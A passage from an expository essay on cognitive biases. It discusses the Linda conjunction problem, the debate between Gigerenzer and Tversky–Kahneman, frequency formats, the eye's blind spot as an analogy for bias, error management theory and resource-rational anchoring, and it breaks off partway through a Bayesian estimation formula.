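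To find out what people understood, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the rule. Each student then explained the task to an imaginary participant who did not know the German word for "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave none of that kind.

In a second experiment, students in Salzburg first used the description of Linda to judge how good an example she was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller. They then ranked the statements by probability. An experimenter would be unlikely to ask the same question twice, so the students had reason to think that "probable" meant something other than "typical". Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud.

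The conversation accounts for some of the 85%, but it is unclear how much. The most common paraphrase of "probable" was "possibility", which does not excuse the answer, because it is at least as possible that Linda is a bank teller as that she is a feminist bank teller. Reading "probable" as "makes a good story" would excuse it. The description of Linda was still useful to someone who took "probable" mathematically, since it helps to decide whether she is more likely to be a social worker or to sell insurance, and the original task asked people to rank both.

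The improvement in Salzburg is also less impressive than it looks. Of the 16 students who ranked the feminist bank teller last while thinking aloud, only five mentioned that one group contains the other. Another seven reached the correct ranking through a mistaken belief that the two roles were too incompatible for anyone to combine.

Tversky and Kahneman had already considered several misunderstandings, such as taking "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. They tested for this kind of reading with 103 hospital doctors, who ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors judged a rare symptom together with a common one to be more likely than the rare symptom alone.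 Of the 62 doctors asked whether they had taken "partial paralysis" to mean paralysis and nothing else, 60 said they had not.

Another test did not use the word "probability". Students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones, which the experimenters would roll 20 times. They won $25 if the sequence they picked turned up. One option was RGRRR and another was GRGRRR, the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence cannot turn up without the shorter one, but 65% of the students who played for real money picked it.

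Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the students may have ignored the order and thought only about the number of each colour. On that reading the students chose well, because the probability of two greens and four reds in six rolls is 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for one green and four reds in five rolls. But the reading is strained, because the bet was on a sequence. When another 88 students saw an argument for each option, 76% accepted the argument showing that the shorter sequence was more probable.

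### Counting people instead of judging one

Asking about numbers of people instead of probabilities reduces violations more than any of these clarifications. In the health survey, violations fell from 65% to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had had a heart attack, instead of what percentage had. They fell to 11% when the students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked how many of 200 women who fitted Linda's description were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in another.

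The two sides explain this differently. Tversky and Kahneman think that people who picture individuals can see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the main reason is that "how many" has only one meaning. To support this, they kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, Linda, was a bank teller, and 67% of students broke the rule. Only 16% did when asked "how many" without being given a total.

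But the ambiguity of the word "probability" cannot be the whole explanation, because neither of these versions of the health survey used it, and violations still fell by 40 points when counts replaced percentages. The type of answer matters too. Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves estimate that having people estimate quantities instead of ranking statements accounts for about 30 of the 70 points between the usual Linda problem and the version with counts.

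Frequencies also help with base rates. Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002), in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, describe a problem that Casscells and colleagues gave to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. As in the breast cancer problem, most people who test positive are healthy, and the chance that one of them has the disease is only about 2%. Only 18% of respondents gave an answer close to 2%, and 45% answered 95%.

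Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two evolutionary psychologists, rewrote the problem using numbers of people, and 76% of their participants got it right. The new version also stated that the test never misses a sick person and that the 1,000 people were a random sample, neither of which was in the original. Cosmides and Tooby still attribute most of the improvement to the frequencies. Most of Enke's students in Nairobi still got their base-rate problem wrong when they saw counts and a diagram, so the gain is not always so large.

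Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied to Gigerenzer that judgments of frequency can show large and systematic biases too. In an example from their 1983 work, one group of students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" appear in four pages of a novel, and another group estimated how many seven-letter words have "n" as their sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. The students were estimating frequencies, but nobody saw both questions, so nothing prompted them to compare the two groups of words. Most judgments outside a laboratory are similar, in that a doctor or a judge considers one possibility and rarely has a broader one to compare it with.

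Gigerenzer (1996) replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that Kahneman and Tversky had oversimplified his position on frequency formats. His main complaints were that they judged people by norms that were too narrow, and that they defined heuristics such as representativeness so loosely that these could explain any result.

### A slip or a way of reasoning

If conjunction errors were slips, such as ticking the wrong box, their frequency should not depend much on what the question is about, but it does. Almost everybody obeyed the conjunction rule when Tversky and Kahneman removed the description and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman. In another problem, 58% of students thought that a man in a survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the man over 55 was a different person from the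 man with the heart attack. People make the error more often when the extra detail seems to fit or explain the rest.

People who violate the conjunction rule may still know it. Tversky and Kahneman call an answer a fallacy only if most people who give it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real error of thought, that they would probably have made it again, and that they should have known better. Many people react this way. When 24 doctors discussed their conjunction errors as a group, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. One student who accepted the rule said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

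Others were harder to persuade. Of 58 students who saw an argument for each answer, 65% were more convinced by the argument that Linda resembles a feminist than by the argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman compare those 65% to a child who knows that pouring water into another glass doesn't change the amount, but still thinks the taller glass holds more because the child doesn't see that the principle settles the question.

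Cohen would call this a failure of performance, and Tversky and Kahneman call it a conceptual error. Both sides would predict much the same response from the person next time, so the choice of label matters less than it seems.

### What the answers of abler people can show

Starting in the late 1990s, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared people's answers with their scores on tests of cognitive ability. On several tasks, including the Linda problem and the abstract card problem, people with higher scores were more likely to give the standard answer. They found little or no such pattern on some base-rate problems. In later studies, where each person saw only one version of a problem, ability made little difference to several biases, including framing and anchoring.

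Training in statistics had a similar effect in 1983. Only 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses broke the rule when they rated the two statements, but 85% of the doctoral students broke it when the statements were mixed into a list of eight. Ability and training seem to help people apply the rule once they notice that it is relevant, but not to notice its relevance.

Stanovich and West also took their results as evidence about the norm. If people who understand a problem better tend to move towards the standard answer, that is a reason to trust that answer. It also counts against the idea that the popular answer comes from a subtle inference about what the experimenter meant, because we might then expect people who are good at subtle inferences to give it more often.

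The correlation between test scores and the standard answer is suggestive evidence at best. Tests of ability reward people for setting context aside and working out what the examiner wants, so high scorers may be more likely to take "probable" in the mathematical sense. They may also have had more lessons in probability, and able people can agree on a wrong principle. The correlation makes it less likely that the standard answer is just a convention among psychologists. But the conjunction rule is justified because feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, and that reason would be just as good if every high scorer denied it. If a norm has no justification of this kind, the fact that high scorers follow it does not provide one.

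### How much of the quarrel is rhetoric

Samuels and colleagues argue that the two camps disagree much less than they appear to, because the claims they are committed to can both be true. Researchers in the tradition of Tversky and Kahneman claim that people regularly misjudge probabilities on many problems, often because they rely on heuristics. Gigerenzer and the evolutionary psychologists claim that people do well on many other problems, especially those about frequencies, because they have mental mechanisms that evolved to handle them.

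Each side has also made more dramatic statements, which the other side has tended to attack. One writer called humans "uniformly probability-blind", while Gigerenzer wrote that cognitive illusions "disappear". Tversky and Kahneman never showed that people have only faulty heuristics, and in their more careful statements they said that people also use other methods.

Samuels and colleagues also argue that Gigerenzer must accept that people make errors. He and his collaborators teach doctors to convert probabilities into frequencies, and they report that this improves diagnoses. The training could not have improved the doctors' answers unless something was wrong with them before.

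Stating the problem in frequencies may improve doctors' answers without improving their reasoning. Someone who struggles with a question in French may do better in English even though their logic is no better, and Gigerenzer could say that frequencies help doctors in the same way. But a patient who is told she has a 95% chance of having a disease, when the true figure is 2%, may have an operation she doesn't need, whether her doctor reasoned badly or misunderstood the question.

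Even without the rhetoric, the two sides disagree about whether the laws of probability are the right standard for judgments about a single person in every context, and whether representativeness is an explanation or just a name for the result. They also disagree about how much can be learned from the experiments about ordinary life. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce conjunction errors, so the 85% figure does not measure how often people make them elsewhere.

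This dispute has practical consequences, because some economists want governments to steer people away from their mistakes. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, argues that these economists see biases where there are none. Other defenders of human rationality would rather judge people by whether they achieve their goals than by the laws of logic and probability. Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, supports this standard but finds a good deal of evidence that people often fail to meet it too.

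### Errors on almost any standard, and errors on a contested one

Some biases are errors whichever side is right. Nobody thinks a spin of a wheel is evidence about the membership of the United Nations, so people who let it influence their estimates are making a mistake. The hospital problem is about a frequency, a count of days in a year, so a frequentist has no reason to object to it. Overconfidence also shows up in a count of how often the true value falls outside the limits people set. People who contradict their own considered judgment, like the doctors who were dismayed by their rankings, are wrong by a standard they accept.

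The Linda problem is harder to classify. Someone who takes "probable" to mean "plausible" has made no error of probability. But betting that Linda is a feminist bank teller, rather than simply a bank teller, is an error however one interprets the word. The norm for using base rates is clear when an experimenter actually draws names at random, but less clear when a doctor has to decide which population a patient belongs to.

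Whether a framing effect is an error depends on whether the two versions of the choice are equivalent. Almost everyone agrees that wording alone should not change a choice about 600 lives. But a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and then the two versions describe different programmes. If people agree that the versions mean the same thing and still choose differently, they contradict themselves.

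The most contested cases are about risk. Many people make pairs of choices that prospect theory predicts and expected utility theory rules out, for example because they put extra value on a certain prize. Some change one of the two choices when they see the arithmetic, which suggests that they had made a mistake. Others keep both and say that certainty has value in itself. Someone who accepts expected utility theory will still call them irrational, but it is hard to show that they are wrong by their own standards.

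## Errors that come from how the mind is built, and the comparison with the eye's blind spot

Showing that an answer is wrong does not explain the error. A student who overestimates the chance of cancer after a positive test may never have learned how to combine a base rate with a test result, or she may have misread the question. It may also be that the human mind is built in a way that makes such questions hard, however clearly they are worded. Many writers on biases favour this last explanation, and they often compare biases to the eye's blind spot.

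### The shape of the machinery

In *What's a Bias, Again?*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the word "bias" only for errors that come from the shape of mental machinery that all humans share. He excludes errors with other causes, such as information that is missing or hard to get, too little computing power in the brain, false beliefs, cultural customs and brain damage.

Plato's ignorance of the theory of relativity was not a bias, because he had no way of getting the evidence for it. Suppose Plato also thought that philosophers would make the best kings. If he thought so because he was a philosopher and humans have an evolved tendency to promote themselves, that was a bias. If he thought so because his father had taught him that everyone should try to put their own profession in charge, the error came from his upbringing. The belief is the same in both cases, so nobody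 can tell from the belief alone whether it is a bias in Yudkowsky's sense.

He uses "cognitive bias" more narrowly than psychologists usually do. In the usual sense, an error is a cognitive bias if it recurs in one direction under the same conditions, and an experiment can show this without showing what causes the error.

Errors from the availability heuristic fit Yudkowsky's definition well. He does not call the heuristic a bias, because it is useful, but it leads to biases. For example, the students Tversky and Kahneman tested knew plenty of seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, but they gave a higher estimate for the number ending in "-ing", even though every such word has "n" in sixth place. Human memory finds words by their endings more easily than by their sixth letter, so a mind that knew the same words but looked them up differently would not make this mistake.

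Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, has a small capacity. Someone who hears a twelve-digit number once will probably forget part of it, and any finite mind would lose part of a long enough number. This is a resource limit, a shortage of time, memory, computation or precision that every finite mind faces in some form, so it does not fit the definition.

Many errors involve both kinds of cause. The high-school students who had five seconds to multiply the numbers from 8 down to 1 could hardly have worked out the answer, 40,320. But their median estimate was about 18 times too low, and the median for students who saw the numbers in ascending order was about 79 times too low. The lack of time explains why they were wrong, but not why they were so far off in one direction. A mind with the same five seconds could have learned to correct for this error by multiplying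 its first guess by 20.

The tendency to stop too low therefore looks like a contingent limit, one that comes from how human minds happened to be built and that another workable mind could lack. The best evidence that a limit is contingent is a working mind without it, and sometimes that mind is human. About one in ten of Enke's students in Nairobi solved the base-rate problem even when the numbers were given as percentages. They had ordinary human brains, so a limit on all finite minds can't explain why the others failed. A lack of teaching could explain it, though, in which case the others failed because of what they hadn't learned rather than how their minds were built.

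The gambler's fallacy is also hard to classify as either a false belief or a bias. Yudkowsky says that errors due to false beliefs are much easier to correct than biases, once a person notices them. People who know statistics do avoid the fallacy in simple problems, but they make similar errors in harder ones. Learning statistics seems to correct the belief without removing the tendency behind it.

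### The hole in each eye

In the human eye, the nerve fibres that carry signals to the brain lie in front of the light-sensitive cells, so they have to pass through the retina to leave the eye. They all do so at the optic disc, which has no light-sensitive cells. Ling, Silson and McIntosh (2021), in *Did you see it?*, give typical figures for the resulting gap in vision. Its centre is about 16° from the point the eye is looking at, on the side away from the nose, and about 2° below it. The gap is about 6° wide, or twelve times the width of the full moon, and about 7° high.

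*Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* describes an easy way to find the eye's blind spot. The viewer draws a cross near the left edge of a sheet of paper and a black disc, about a centimetre wide, 11 cm to the right of the cross. With the left eye closed, the viewer looks at the cross from about 40 cm away and slowly moves their head backwards and forwards until the disc vanishes.

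The viewer sees plain paper where the disc was, not a hole. The brain fills in the gap with the brightness, colour, texture and even motion of the surroundings, according to *Asymmetrical color filling-in from the nasal to the temporal side*. When both eyes are open, each eye also covers the other's gap. Ling and colleagues say the evidence points to an active inference by the brain, not just a failure to notice that something is missing. Researchers disagree about where in the brain filling-in happens. *Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot* reports no response to the gap in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, whereas *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* says filling-in can begin there.

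People trust what the brain fills in at the blind spot more than they should. Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues showed 24 people two striped patches, one on each side, and asked which had continuous stripes (*Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, 2017). Sometimes one patch had a small area in the middle where the stripes ran the other way. When this area was visible, people chose the correct patch 98.8% of the time.

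In the crucial trials both patches looked continuous, but the middle of one fell in a blind spot, where an interruption would have been invisible. People favoured that patch by about 15%, even though the other was the sensible choice because they could see its middle. The preference was much weaker just beside the blind spot. When the researchers asked a new group to pick the patch *with* the interruption, people tended to pick the one outside the blind spot, as though they were surer of the stripes their brains had supplied than of the stripes they had seen.

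An eye doesn't need a blind spot. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* explains that an octopus's light-sensitive cells point towards the light and their fibres run directly to the parts of the brain that deal with vision. The fibres leave from the back of the cells, so they don't cross the retina. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* adds that the last common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no eye that formed an image. The two groups therefore evolved camera-like eyes separately, and only the vertebrates' eyes have a blind spot.

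The vertebrate arrangement may still be a good one overall. Baden and Nilsson (2022), in *Is our retina really upside down?*, argue that it has many benefits that evolution might never have exploited if eyes had started the other way round. One drawback is that light has to cross several layers of cells before it reaches the receptors, but according to *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina*, supporting cells called Müller glia guide some of it straight through. Oomens (2024), in *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling*, explores whether the arrangement was an unavoidable result of how the vertebrate eye evolved.

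If this account is right, the blind spot is a drawback of an otherwise good design, and vertebrates may have had no way to avoid it. But it is still a gap in vision, and octopuses see without one. Similarly, the rule behind a bias may be well worth having, and our ancestors may have had no route to a better one, but the answer it gives in a particular case can still be wrong.

### How well the comparison fits

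| | Blind spot | Cognitive bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed place | About 16° to the outer side of where the eye is looking | Recurs under particular conditions, such as seeing an irrelevant number before making an estimate |
| Shared | Healthy eyes all have one, though its size and position vary | The average error has the same direction in many countries, but many individuals do not make it |
| Unnoticed | The brain fills in the gap | People rarely know which rule produced their impression |
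| Structural | Follows from where the nerve leaves the eye | Follows from how a mental rule works, if the causal claim is right |
| Open to compensation | The other eye, or a movement of the head | A ruler, a written calculation or a second opinion |

The comparison with the blind spot is weakest on whether everyone shares the flaw. Yudkowsky says that the machinery behind biases is universal among humans, yet in most experiments many people give the answer counted as correct. He can still be right about the machinery, because the same rule can give different people different answers. For example, Americans and people in Hong Kong placed a rich man at opposite ends of an imaginary city, apparently because each group judged by the cities it knew.

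A more serious difference is that the blind spot is a lack of input. The optic disc sends no signal, so the brain has nothing to process badly. Most biases occur when people already have the information they need. The participants who judged engineers and lawyers knew the proportions and used them correctly when they had no personality sketch, but misused them when they had one. Filling-in is more like a bias than the blind spot itself is, because it usually gives a good answer and people trust it too much when it doesn't.

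Biases also depend on how a question is worded. Violations of the conjunction rule in the Linda problem fell from about 85% to 13% or less when Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked how many of 200 women were bank tellers, whereas no change in the instructions will make the black disc reappear. One could reply that the new question moves the problem out of the mind's blind spot, just as moving the head brings back the disc.

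That reply works only if someone can say in advance where the mind's blind spot is. For the eye, Ling and colleagues wrote a program in which a person moves a flickering dot across the screen and reports where it disappears and reappears. The experimenter can then predict which shapes that person will miss. Psychologists, by contrast, have mostly found biases by observing people's errors. Heuristics such as representativeness are meant to predict those errors, but Gigerenzer complained that they are too vague to do so.

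### Illusions that survive a ruler

Visual illusions are a closer comparison than the blind spot, since the eye receives the relevant light and the error comes from how the brain interprets it. For example, a hill looks closer on a clear day, even to a climber who knows why and packs more water to compensate. In their 1973 report, Tversky and Kahneman added that most people do not know that blur affects their impressions of distance. They thought that people similarly rarely know where their intuitions about probability come from and have little control over them, but can learn to allow for their biases.

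In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length. One has ordinary arrowheads at its ends, and the other has reversed arrowheads, whose fins spread outwards beyond the line. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even after someone measures both with a ruler and finds that they are equal.

The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion seems to vary between cultures. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested people in more than a dozen societies. Adults in Evanston, Illinois, saw the two lines as equal only when the one that looked shorter was about a fifth longer than the other. San foragers in the Kalahari needed hardly any difference. The researchers suggested that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to see the angles in the figure as corners of walls, and so as signs of distance. If that is right, the illusion depends on both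 shared machinery and a particular upbringing, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category of Yudkowsky's distinction between machinery and culture.

Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged this explanation in 2025. They point out that some animals experience the illusion, that it persists in versions without straight lines, and that children who were blind from birth saw it soon after surgery gave them sight. If so, carpentry can hardly be the main cause. They also doubt the quality of the old comparisons between societies, so it is unclear how much the San really differed.

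### Seeing bias in everyone else

People can know about biases without seeing them in themselves. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term "bias blind spot" for the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself. In one of their surveys, Stanford students read descriptions of several biases and rated how subject the typical American and they themselves were to them, on a nine-point scale. Their ratings averaged 6.75 for the typical American and 5.31 for themselves.

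Pronin and her colleagues found the same pattern when students compared themselves with their classmates and when airport travellers compared themselves with other travellers. Stanford students might be less biased than the typical American, but the members of a group cannot on average be less biased than the group. This does not show that any particular person was wrong. In a follow-up study, the researchers told people who had rated themselves as better than average about the tendency to do so. Afterwards, 63% said that their ratings had been accurate and 13% said that they had been too modest.

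Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested in 2012 whether people with higher cognitive ability are better at seeing their own biases. They ran two studies, the first with 482 undergraduates, and asked about classic biases such as anchoring and the neglect of base rates. Students with higher cognitive ability had a bias blind spot at least as large as that of other students. Students without a blind spot were no better than the rest at avoiding the biases.

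Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by their behavior and themselves by introspection. Introspection will not reveal a bias if the rule that caused it works outside awareness. People also have no mental test equivalent to the one that reveals the eye's blind spot, in which they close one eye and stare at a cross.

Training can help, though. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues ran two experiments, each aimed at three biases. Some participants played a computer game that led them into the errors, gave them feedback on their answers and let them practise. Others watched an instructional video. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% or more both times. This is more than one would expect from merely telling people that a bias exists, but at the lower end of the range about three quarters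 of the bias remained two months after the game.

People may do better on a test of bias simply because they recognise it as one. To avoid this problem, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge, in a study reported in 2019, tested business students who had the training with a case they worked through as part of a course. The students had to decide whether to enter a car race. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and nobody told the students that it was connected to the training. Those who did the case after the training were less likely to choose the inferior option, to race, than those who did it before.

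### Who decides what is really there

Describing a bias as a blind spot suggests that a psychologist can check what a person ought to have judged, just as an optometrist can check whether there is a disc on the paper. Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, object that this view stops treating economic man as omniscient but treats the scientist as omniscient instead. Simon wrote that rationality is bounded when it "falls short of omniscience", and Felin and colleagues reply that measuring the shortfall requires someone who sees everything.

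Felin and colleagues use the Ponzo illusion as an example. Two white lines of equal length lie across a picture of railway tracks running to the horizon, and the upper line looks longer. If the picture shows a real scene, the upper line is farther away and would have to be longer to take up the same width on the page. Similarly, a viewer could correctly say that the rails get closer together, as they do in the picture, or that they don't, as on the real railway. Felin and colleagues conclude that the illusion shows how vision works, and that the "error" comes from drawing a three-dimensional world on a flat page. They also doubt that there is a single objective scene for perception to match, since what a creature sees depends on what kind of creature it is.

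Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford reply in *Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017) that this objection applies only to external standards, such as the true distance of a hill. Much of the research on choice instead tests whether a person's own preferences are consistent with each other. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee. She will pay a small fee to swap her coffee for milk, another to swap the milk for tea, and a third to swap the tea for coffee. She now has the drink she started with and less money, so we can tell that something is wrong with her preferences without knowing which drink is best.

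This reply covers much of the catalogue. The Linda problem and framing effects are about consistency. Even the wheel-of-fortune experiment required no knowledge of the United Nations, only two groups whose answers should not have differed. The reply doesn't help with judgments of length and distance, but people can usually check those themselves. Someone who measures the Müller-Lyer lines will accept that her first impression was wrong, unless she thought the question was about how the lines looked.

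Felin and colleagues' objection is stronger when there is no ruler to check against and consistency alone can't settle the question. To be consistent, the woman with the coffee must change at least one of her three preferences, but consistency doesn't determine which one.

### Leftovers

Yudkowsky suggests several ways evolution could have shaped mental machinery so that it produces biases. Evolution may have favoured machinery whose purpose conflicts with accuracy, such as winning political arguments, or has little to do with it, such as believing what the neighbours believe in order to get along with them. It may also have favoured a useful rule that produces errors as a side effect.

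Some biases may arise because the mind is adapted to conditions that no longer hold. A green car looks green at noon and at sunset because the visual system allows for changes in daylight, but it looks brown under a sodium streetlight, which our distant ancestors never encountered. Percentages are also a recent invention, which may be why people often reason better with counts. This explanation is incomplete at best, since three quarters of Enke's students got the base-rate problem wrong even with counts and a diagram.

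A bias in human reasoning could also persist because evolution had no way to remove it, as some flaws in the eye may have. Chater and Oaksford point out that almost any small change to the lens, cornea or retina would probably make the eye worse, even though the eye is not the best possible optical instrument. Turning the retina round might take many steps, and natural selection would tend to remove animals whose eyes were worse at any step.

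These two kinds of leftover call for different words. In an online discussion, *Are Cognitive Biases Design Flaws?*, the person who asked the question preferred to call biases "obsolete", because they must once have been useful. That word suits the trouble with percentages, but not a rule that was never very good and merely beat the alternatives that happened to turn up. Other contributors made roughly this point, and one added that evolution's "goals" are not his own, since he cares about the truth even when it doesn't help him reproduce.

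Such histories are easy to invent and hard to check, even for the eye. The New York Times (2026) reported a proposal by Baden, Nilsson and their colleagues that the vertebrate retina began in a single eye on top of the head of a small burrowing animal, about 560 million years ago. Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist who was not involved in the work, called the idea compelling but said that "the jury is still out". Biologists can at least test it by comparing cells in living animals, and they have fossils with traces of eyes from 518 million years ago, whereas habits of reasoning leave no fossils. An evolutionary story about a bias deserves more belief if it predicts something new, such as a way of presenting a problem that should make the error disappear, than if someone made it up to fit a known error.

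### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, makes the bolder claim that some biases are adaptations in their own right. When one kind of mistake does much more harm than another, a creature that makes many minor mistakes to avoid a few serious ones will do better than one that makes as few mistakes as possible.

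Suppose a hiker hears a rustle in the grass, and let $p$ be the probability that it is a snake. If she jumps away and there is no snake, she pays the cost of a false alarm, $C_{\text{false alarm}}$. If she walks on and there is a snake, she pays the cost of a miss, $C_{\text{miss}}$. Jumping therefore has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$, and walking on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. She should jump when

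$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}},$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a wasted jump does 1 unit of harm and a snakebite does 99, a hiker who hears a rustle is better off jumping whenever the chance of a snake is above 1%. Suppose that 5% of rustles are snakes. Over 100 rustles, a hiker who always jumps suffers 95 units of harm from wasted jumps, while one who never jumps suffers 5 × 99 = 495 from bites. The first hiker is right to jump every time, even though 95 of the 100 rustles are not snakes. People accept smoke alarms that go off over burnt toast for the same reason.

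Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson objected in 2010 that this calculation doesn't require the hiker to believe anything false. The formula takes the true probability of a snake and how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, and gives a cautious action. A hiker who correctly thinks there is a 5% chance of a snake will jump, and if asked, she can say it was probably the wind.

Exaggerating the danger as well would make things worse. Suppose she feels 50% sure of a snake when the real chance is 5%, which multiplies the odds by 19, and she exaggerates smaller risks by the same factor. If she still jumps whenever she feels more than 1% sure, she will jump at real risks of about 1 in 1,900, because she has counted the harm of a bite twice, in her threshold and in her belief.

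False beliefs could help a simpler animal. If it could jump only when it thought a snake was more likely than not, it would do best with beliefs that overstated the odds of a snake by a factor of 99, because it would then jump once the real risk passed 1%. The same beliefs would mislead it in every other decision that depended on snakes but where mistakes had different consequences, such as whether to give up a good feeding ground.

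Error management therefore explains a false belief only if the mind cannot keep its estimate of a risk separate from its decision about what to do. Some evidence suggests that perception mixes the two. Listeners tend to judge that an approaching sound will reach them sooner than it does, which leaves them extra time to get out of the way, and they make this error even in a laboratory with nothing to avoid. It is harder to tell with most cautious behaviour, because a hiker might jump at every rustle whether they think a snake is 5% likely or 95% likely.

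## Biases as a good use of limited time, memory and precision

Many psychologists and economists think that even a well-designed mind would have many of our biases if it had little time, a small memory and imprecise senses. On this view, someone whose estimates are wrong in a predictable direction may be thinking as well as anyone could with the same resources. These biases would therefore differ from the blind spot in the human eye, which a different design could avoid, as the octopus eye does.

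### Paying for thought

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a formula. They call the view resource rationality: a mind is rational if it makes the best use of its limited resources. For a single judgment or choice, the best mental strategy $h$ is the one with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of } h)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of using } h].$$

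The first term is the expected utility of the judgment or choice the strategy produces. The second is the value of what else the person could have done with the same time and attention. Suppose a shopper who compares every phone contract in detail saves €50 on average and spends five hours on it, while one who looks at three well-known contracts saves €40 and spends an hour. If an hour is worth €10, the thorough method is worth €50 − (5 × €10) = €0 and the quick one is worth €40 − €10 = €30. The quick method is better, although it will often miss the best contract.

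A shopper who worked out the best strategy every time would need time and effort for that too, and would first have to decide whether it was worth doing. Lieder and Griffiths avoid this regress by supposing that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the searching for good rules, so people can simply use them. They don't expect the rules to be perfect, since learning and evolution are also limited.

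### Stopping before the answer is right

Anchoring is the best-developed example. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, treat an estimate as the end of a series of small adjustments. The person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a random change. They move to the new number if it seems more plausible, and half the time if it seems half as plausible. Statisticians use the same procedure to approximate probabilities that are too complicated to calculate. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but each step takes time and the later ones help less.

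A simplified version shows why stopping early can be better. Suppose someone's first guess is 32 units too low and each adjustment halves the error. Each unit of error in the final answer costs them one cent, and each adjustment takes three cents' worth of time.

| Adjustment | Error before | Error after | Saving | Worth three cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 16 | 16 cents | Yes |
| Second | 16 | 8 | 8 cents | Yes |
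| Third | 8 | 4 | 4 cents | Yes |
| Fourth | 4 | 2 | 2 cents | No |

This person should stop after three adjustments, when the answer is still four units too low. Someone who started 32 units too high should stop when the answer is four units too high. If time mattered twice as much, both should stop after two adjustments, eight units off. If errors mattered twice as much instead, a fourth adjustment would be worth making.

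Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people respond to penalties for time and error. Participants first saw ten past departures. They then saw a bus timetable and the time a man reached the stop, and predicted when he would leave. Each prediction earned up to 100 points. In some rounds participants lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. The first experiment, which had usable answers from 24 people, left participants to find their own starting point. The second, which had usable answers from 43, supplied an anchor by asking whether the man would leave before or after a particular time.

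The researchers estimated how far people moved from their starting point towards the actual departure time:

| Points lost for | Own starting point | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor error | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted more when the penalty for errors was high and less when the penalty for time was high. This is good evidence that they trade speed against accuracy, but not that they find the best balance. When only time was penalized, the best policy was to click anywhere immediately, but people still moved a fifth of the way or more. They also cared about things other than points. In the first experiment, 100 points were worth one cent, so someone who wanted to finish quickly had little reason to care about the points.

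Some of the shortfall comes from uncertainty rather than anchoring. Nobody can tell from a timetable exactly how late a bus will be, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would vary less than the real departures do. This uncertainty can't explain the differences between the rows, though, because the forecasting problem was much the same in each.

The results from Nairobi are harder to fit into the model. Enke and colleagues multiplied the reward for accuracy by 100, and the anchor affected estimates just as strongly as before. In the simplified example, multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 would lead people to make six or seven more adjustments, which would cut the remaining error to about a hundredth of its size. Incentives may help only people who know which way to adjust, as the participants who had studied the bus departures often did. But that explanation requires a different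 model, because people in the original model don't need to know the direction in advance. They tend to reject changes that make their estimate less plausible.

### Estimates that lean towards the usual value

Even unlimited time would not remove every bias, because senses and memory are imprecise. Suppose the quantities that a person meets average 50 and have variance $\sigma_0^2$. Each observation $m$ is the true value plus noise, which averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. If both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the best estimate as

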